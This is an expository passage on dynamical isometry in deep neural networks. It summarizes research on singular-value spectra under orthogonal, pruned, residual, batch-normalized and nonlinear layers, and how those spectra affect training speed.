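A network has dynamical isometry if all singular values of its input-output map lie close to 1. Saxe and colleagues proposed the condition to explain their results from training deep linear networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

### The MNIST experiment

The networks had between 3 and 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices), with 1000 neurons in each hidden layer. At every depth, Saxe and colleagues tried twenty learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that trained fastest. They counted the iterations until the training error fell below a threshold corresponding to nearly complete learning. Tuning each depth separately matters because the best learning rate falls roughly as 1/L, so a single rate would have favored some depths.

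Learning time grew with depth for independent random weights of the usual scale but stayed flat for random orthogonal weights. The gap was modest at about six layers, a typical depth for large applications at the time, and widened as layers were added. The text describes the independent weights as Gaussian and the figure caption describes them as uniform, but the difference should matter little at width 1000, since the limiting spectrum depends only on the variance.

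A third method, greedy pretraining, gave the same flat curve as orthogonal weights. It first trains the network, layer by layer, to reproduce its input. Afterwards, the singular vectors of neighboring layers line up, and the product has singular values near 1 along the main directions of the data. Unlike orthogonal weights, greedy pretraining helps with the real task only if the input directions that matter for the target are also the main directions of variation in the inputs. Saxe and colleagues found that MNIST approximately meets this condition.

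Du and Hu's theorem is consistent with Gaussian networks this wide failing to train quickly, because MNIST images have 784 pixels and the data rank r can therefore be several hundred. With r = 784, Lr/n is above 1 with two weight matrices and reaches 78 with 99, far outside the range in which a Gaussian product nearly preserves the data directions.

### Removing neurons or weights

Orthogonal layers give κ = 1 at every depth, but small changes can destroy this. Deleting one neuron from every layer of an orthogonal network leaves each weight matrix as an n × n block of an (n+1) × (n+1) orthogonal matrix. Dong (2025), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of truncated orthogonal matrices*, gives the growth rates for products of such blocks. If the full matrices have size n + l, the kth exponent is

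½[ψ((n−k+1)/2) − ψ((n−k+1+l)/2)].

For l = 1, the smallest Lyapunov exponent is ½[ψ(½) − ψ(1)] = −log 2 and the largest is about −1/(2n), so the condition number κ of a very deep product nearly doubles with each added layer.

Each block preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to one direction, so L blocks preserve all lengths in a subspace of dimension at least n − L. In a ten-layer network of width 1000, at least 990 singular values still equal 1. For this kind of network, κ greatly overstates how hard it is to pass a typical signal through.

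Pruning sets individual weights to zero instead of removing whole neurons. If it removes a random share s of the weights in a Gaussian network, the weight variance drops to (1 − s)/n and the largest singular value is multiplied by (1 − s)^(L/2). Removing half the weights in each of 20 layers shrinks it about a thousandfold. Dadoun and colleagues prove, for wide ReLU networks, that dividing the remaining weights by √(1 − s) restores the largest singular value. Removing the smallest weights instead of random ones requires a different factor, because the remaining weights then carry most of the variance. In simulations at width 256, the rescaling for random pruning worked until about 99 percent of the weights were removed. Rescaling restores the scale of J, but the pruned network remains as ill-conditioned as a dense Gaussian one.

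### Layers close to the identity

In a linear residual network, each layer multiplies its input by I + A, where A holds the random weights. Suppose the entries of A are independent, with mean zero and variance δ/n. The squared singular values of the layer are the eigenvalues of

(I + A)ᵀ(I + A) = I + (A + Aᵀ) + AᵀA.

In a wide layer AᵀA has mean eigenvalue δ, so x has mean 1 + δ. The symmetric part A + Aᵀ adds 2δ to the variance of x, and AᵀA adds δ². Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the relative variance,

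(2δ + δ²)/(1 + δ)² = 1 − 1/(1 + δ)².

Relative variances add across layers, just as variances did when the mean was 1. At the usual weight variance, δ = 1, each residual layer adds ¾ and a plain Gaussian layer adds 1, so the shortcut alone removes only a quarter of the relative variance. The mean of x also now doubles with every layer. *Spectrum concentration in deep residual learning* (Ling, He and Qiu, 2018) computed the spectrum of fully connected residual networks of width 400 with standard weights and no normalization. By ten layers most singular values were close to zero and many others were extremely large.

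The remedy is to shrink the random part as the network gets deeper. If δ = c/L, where c is the total variance added over all layers, the relative variance of the whole product tends to 2c as L grows. Each layer changes the logarithm of a signal's length by a random amount of order 1/√L, and these changes partly cancel, so their sum over L layers is of order 1.

Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, found the full spectrum. The S-transform of one layer is 1 − (c/L)(1 + 2z), up to terms of order 1/L². Multiplying L of these gives

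S(z) = e^(−c(1+2z)), and hence M⁻¹(z) = (1 + 1/z) e^(c(1+2z)).

Apart from a constant factor e^c, this is the formula found earlier for a Gaussian network whose inputs lie in r directions, with 2c in place of Lr/n. The edges of the spectrum follow in the same way, and the condition number simplifies to

κ = (1 + c + √(c² + 2c)) · e^√(c² + 2c).

The singular values run from 1/√κ to √κ, so the strongest amplification equals the strongest attenuation.

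| Total added variance c | Smallest s | Largest s | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 4.6 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 1,100 | 1.3 × 10⁶ |

A network of 100 residual layers with c = 1 has a condition number of about 21, compared with about 10¹⁸⁰ for a plain Gaussian network of width 1000 and the same depth.

The limit is the same whether the random part is Gaussian or a scaled orthogonal matrix. The activation function affects it only through its average squared slope, which multiplies c. The formula assumes large depth, but Tarnowski and colleagues found that it already matched simulations at ten layers and width 500. They also point out that starting every added branch at zero makes J exactly the identity. Ling and colleagues found that residual networks with weight variance scaled by 1/L learned orders of magnitude faster than those with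 standard weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

### Normalization between layers

Dividing all the activations of a layer by one number keeps signals at a sensible size but leaves κ unchanged. Batch normalization instead divides each neuron's activation by that neuron's root mean square over a batch of inputs. Different neurons get different factors, so the relative sizes of the singular values can change. The factors also depend on the inputs, so a linear network with batch normalization is no longer strictly linear.

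*Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* studies the matrix of one layer's activations for a whole batch. Without normalization, this matrix, rescaled to a fixed norm, tends to rank one as a Gaussian linear network gets deeper. The same happens in a residual network if the random part has a fixed scale, which is consistent with relative variance accumulating from layer to layer. With batch normalization, the average number of singular values above a fixed threshold has a lower bound that grows with width and does not decline with depth.

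The proof assumes full-rank inputs, weights distributed symmetrically around zero, and residual links with a small random part. In simulations, the bound also held without residual links. The bound covers only the number of directions that survive, so κ can still be large. Batch normalization equalizes the sizes of the neurons' activations but leaves their correlations in place. Multiplying the activations by a full matrix that removes all these correlations would make the singular values equal, but it would take much more computation.

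The paper also tests whether the starting rank affects training. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, plain networks of more than about ten layers barely learned in the time allowed, while batch-normalized ones lost little accuracy at up to 32 layers. This comparison changes the architecture as well as the rank, so two further experiments changed the starting weights instead:

- With starting weights chosen to undo the rank-preserving effect of batch normalization, two standard image networks, VGG and ResNet, failed to fit CIFAR-10. ResNet has residual links as well as normalization.
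- A few preliminary steps that raised the rank of each layer's activations allowed very deep plain networks to train faster than batch-normalized ones.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between rank and speed, though changing the starting weights can also alter other properties of a network. They suggest that training still depends on the starting spectrum even with residual links and normalization, which work well partly because standard starting weights suit them.

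### What a nonlinearity changes

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian replaces the end-to-end matrix. It is a product of factors DW, where W is a weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing the activation function's slope at each neuron. Even if W is orthogonal, D stretches some directions more than others.

The calculation is simplest when every slope is 0 or 1. Let p be the share of neurons with slope 1, and multiply the orthogonal weights by 1/√p to keep the mean of x at 1. One layer then has a share p of its squared singular values at 1/p and the rest at zero, which gives a variance of (1 − p)/p. For L layers the variance is L(1 − p)/p. Pennington and colleagues found that the largest squared singular value is

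x_max = ((1 − p)/p) · L^L/(L−1)^(L−1),

which holds once L(1 − p) is at least 1.

For a ReLU, p is ½ whatever the size of the signals, because about half of a random layer's neurons receive a negative input. The first factor is then 1, and the rest equals the upper edge for L − 1 Gaussian linear layers. At a hundred layers, x_max is about 270, so s₁ is about 16. In a ReLU network with orthogonal weights, x_max still grows linearly with depth, but is half as large as with Gaussian weights.

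The hard tanh leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and is flat outside that range, so keeping the signals small can bring p as close to 1 as desired. With p = 1 − 1/L, x_max stays close to e, and s₁ close to 1.65, at any depth. A hundred-layer network needs p = 0.99, which means neuron inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.39. Gaussian weights cannot benefit in the same way, because with them the variance of the squared singular values is L/p, which is never below L.

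"Near isometry" here describes the upper part of the spectrum and the variance. Every neuron with slope zero removes a direction, so in the wide limit a share 1 − p of the singular values is exactly zero. This share is half for a ReLU network and 1 percent for the hard-tanh example, so κ is infinite in both cases. Ordinary tanh avoids this problem because it flattens gradually and its slope never reaches zero.

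Saxe and colleagues tested numerically how the scale of the weights affects the Jacobian's singular values. They multiplied orthogonal weights by a gain g in a 100-layer network with 1000 neurons per layer and a saturating nonlinearity. When g was below 1, the Jacobian had extremely small singular values. When g was above 1, the combination of amplification by the weights and damping by the nonlinearity spread the singular values out. At g = 1, a sizable fraction stayed within a range of order 1. Later, Pennington and colleagues showed that for several nonlinearities the spectrum can approach a limiting shape concentrated around 1 as depth goes to infinity.

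### Training nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10

To find out whether the spectrum affects training speed, Pennington and colleagues trained networks of depth 200 and width 400 on CIFAR-10. They compared tanh networks with weight variances of 1.05/n and 2/n and ReLU networks with variance 2/n, using both Gaussian and orthogonal weights for each. The biases kept the mean squared singular value at 1 in every case, so gradients neither vanished nor exploded on average, but the shape of the spectrum differed between networks.

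Pennington and colleagues trained each network for 100,000 steps with four optimizers: plain stochastic gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. The last two rescale the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. They tuned the learning rate for every combination and averaged the results over 30 networks.

Orthogonal tanh networks with the smaller variance learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. The ranking was the same with all four optimizers. Tanh and ReLU networks differ in nonlinearity as well as conditioning, so it is more informative to compare Gaussian and orthogonal weights within each type of network. Orthogonal weights had a clear advantage in tanh networks with the smaller variance, which they bring close to isometry. They made little difference in the other two types, which neither kind of weights brings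 close to isometry. For the tanh networks with the smaller variance, the choice between Gaussian and orthogonal weights also mattered more than the choice of optimizer.

A second set of experiments measured how training time depends on depth L in orthogonal tanh networks with small signals. The best learning rate fell as 1/L, and the number of steps to reach 25 percent accuracy grew as √L. Deeper networks therefore take longer to train even close to isometry, unlike orthogonal linear networks. The 25 percent target is low, since random guessing gives 10 percent, so the √L law describes early training.

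Networks learned fastest, reached the highest test accuracy and stayed near isometry longest during training when their neuron inputs started with a small but nonzero variance. Shrinking that variance toward zero brings a tanh network closer to isometry at the start, but also makes it almost linear, and a linear network cannot fit complicated data.

### Optimizers that orthogonalize the update

Some newer optimizers set all nonzero singular values of a layer's update to the same value, so the weights move as far along a direction with a tiny gradient as along one with a large gradient.

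At width 1, the orthogonalized update is the sign of the gradient times the learning rate η. Each weight therefore moves by η per step however small its gradient is, so the weights can reach a useful size after about 1/η steps, provided that the computer can still determine the sign. This would remove the exponential delay that Shamir proved for gradient descent.

In wider networks the effect should be more limited. A change Δ in layer i alters the outputs by AᵢΔBᵢX, so the products above and below the layer still attenuate it. Under gradient descent they attenuate it twice, once in computing the gradient and again in passing the change on to the output, which is why their singular values appear squared in the Gram matrix P. Orthogonalization removes only the first attenuation, and it also enlarges gradient components that are mostly rounding error or batch sampling noise. The starting spectrum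 should therefore still affect training, though less strongly than under gradient descent.

### Learning one direction at a time

Well-separated singular values may also help. Trained networks often respond strongly to a few input directions and weakly to the rest, and researchers have linked this low-rank structure to good performance on new data. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* argues that depth produces this structure because it makes the singular values grow at different rates.

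The paper's model is a product of Gaussian layers with fixed diagonal gates between them, as in a ReLU network whose active neurons do not change. In the first of three steps, the paper proves that if each gate leaves a minimum number of neurons active, the leading singular values grow or shrink at distinct exponential rates, even though the gates make the layers singular. It also gives a correction of order 1/L for finite depth. As printed, the correction to (1/L) log s₁ is negative, but it should be positive because s₁ is at least ‖Jv‖ for any fixed unit vector v, and the mean of (1/L) log ‖Jv‖ equals the first exponent.

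Next, the paper considers a product J = AB with B fixed. It proves that as the ratio between successive leading singular values of A goes to infinity, the main output directions of J converge to those of A, provided that B does not collapse the corresponding input directions. The misalignment between two directions shrinks in proportion to the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger.

The last step, on training, assumes that every partial product has exactly exponential singular values and nearly the same singular vectors as J. Under these assumptions, each singular value of J follows the growth law that Saxe and colleagues derived for separate modes, up to a factor that corrects for the scale. This result does not need their assumption that the layers start out aligned. Large singular values adapt faster than small ones, so the network learns one direction after another. However,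 the two theorems do not imply the assumptions about partial products. The paper calls these assumptions deliberately strong and predicts that they will fail for very short partial products.

The experiments, at width 128, measured alignment by comparing the output directions of a whole linear product with those of its last half. The alignment coefficient approaches 1 when each direction matches its counterpart or a close neighbor. At initialization it was 0.26 for two layers, 0.49 for ten and 0.84 for twenty. The top singular values of a Gaussian product separate clearly only when L is comparable to 2n, which is 256 here, so at twenty layers the leading directions match as groups rather than individually. After training on MNIST at depth ten, alignment was stronger and extended to shorter partial products, and the singular values had split into two clusters, one of large values and one of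 small values.

A network can still learn sequentially from a well-conditioned start. In the equations for separate modes, each mode's waiting time is inversely proportional to its target strength, so a network whose modes all start at the same small strength learns the strongest part of the target first. An orthogonal matrix multiplied by a small number has κ = 1 and gives such a start. Unequal starting strengths can delay the learning of an important direction if it starts weak.

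Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, find low-rank learning from a start that does not distort the data at all. They let the width go to infinity with the depth and the number of training examples N fixed. Let K be the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by the input dimension, and let y be the vector of desired outputs. At initialization, the inner products between the activations in every hidden layer also equal K. After one gradient step, those in layer ℓ become

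K + (η² d_ℓ/N²) K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + ⋯ + ℓ².

The added term has rank one, points toward the target, and is 385 times stronger in the tenth layer than in the first. Simulations of a ten-layer network came closer to this formula as the width increased.

To see whether the new features help, Bhandarkar and Hanin used them in ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. Using the new features multiplies the original prediction by a constant of at least 1, which partly reverses the penalty's shrinkage but also amplifies noise. This can lower the test error when the inputs vary strongly along one direction, that direction helps predict the target, and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or the strong direction is unrelated to the target, no step size or penalty does better than well-tuned ridge regression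 on the original inputs.

Depth therefore strengthens target-related directions even when the initial layers preserve the geometry of the training data. The analysis takes the width to infinity at fixed depth, so it cannot show whether the distortion that appears when L/n is not small would increase or reduce this benefit.
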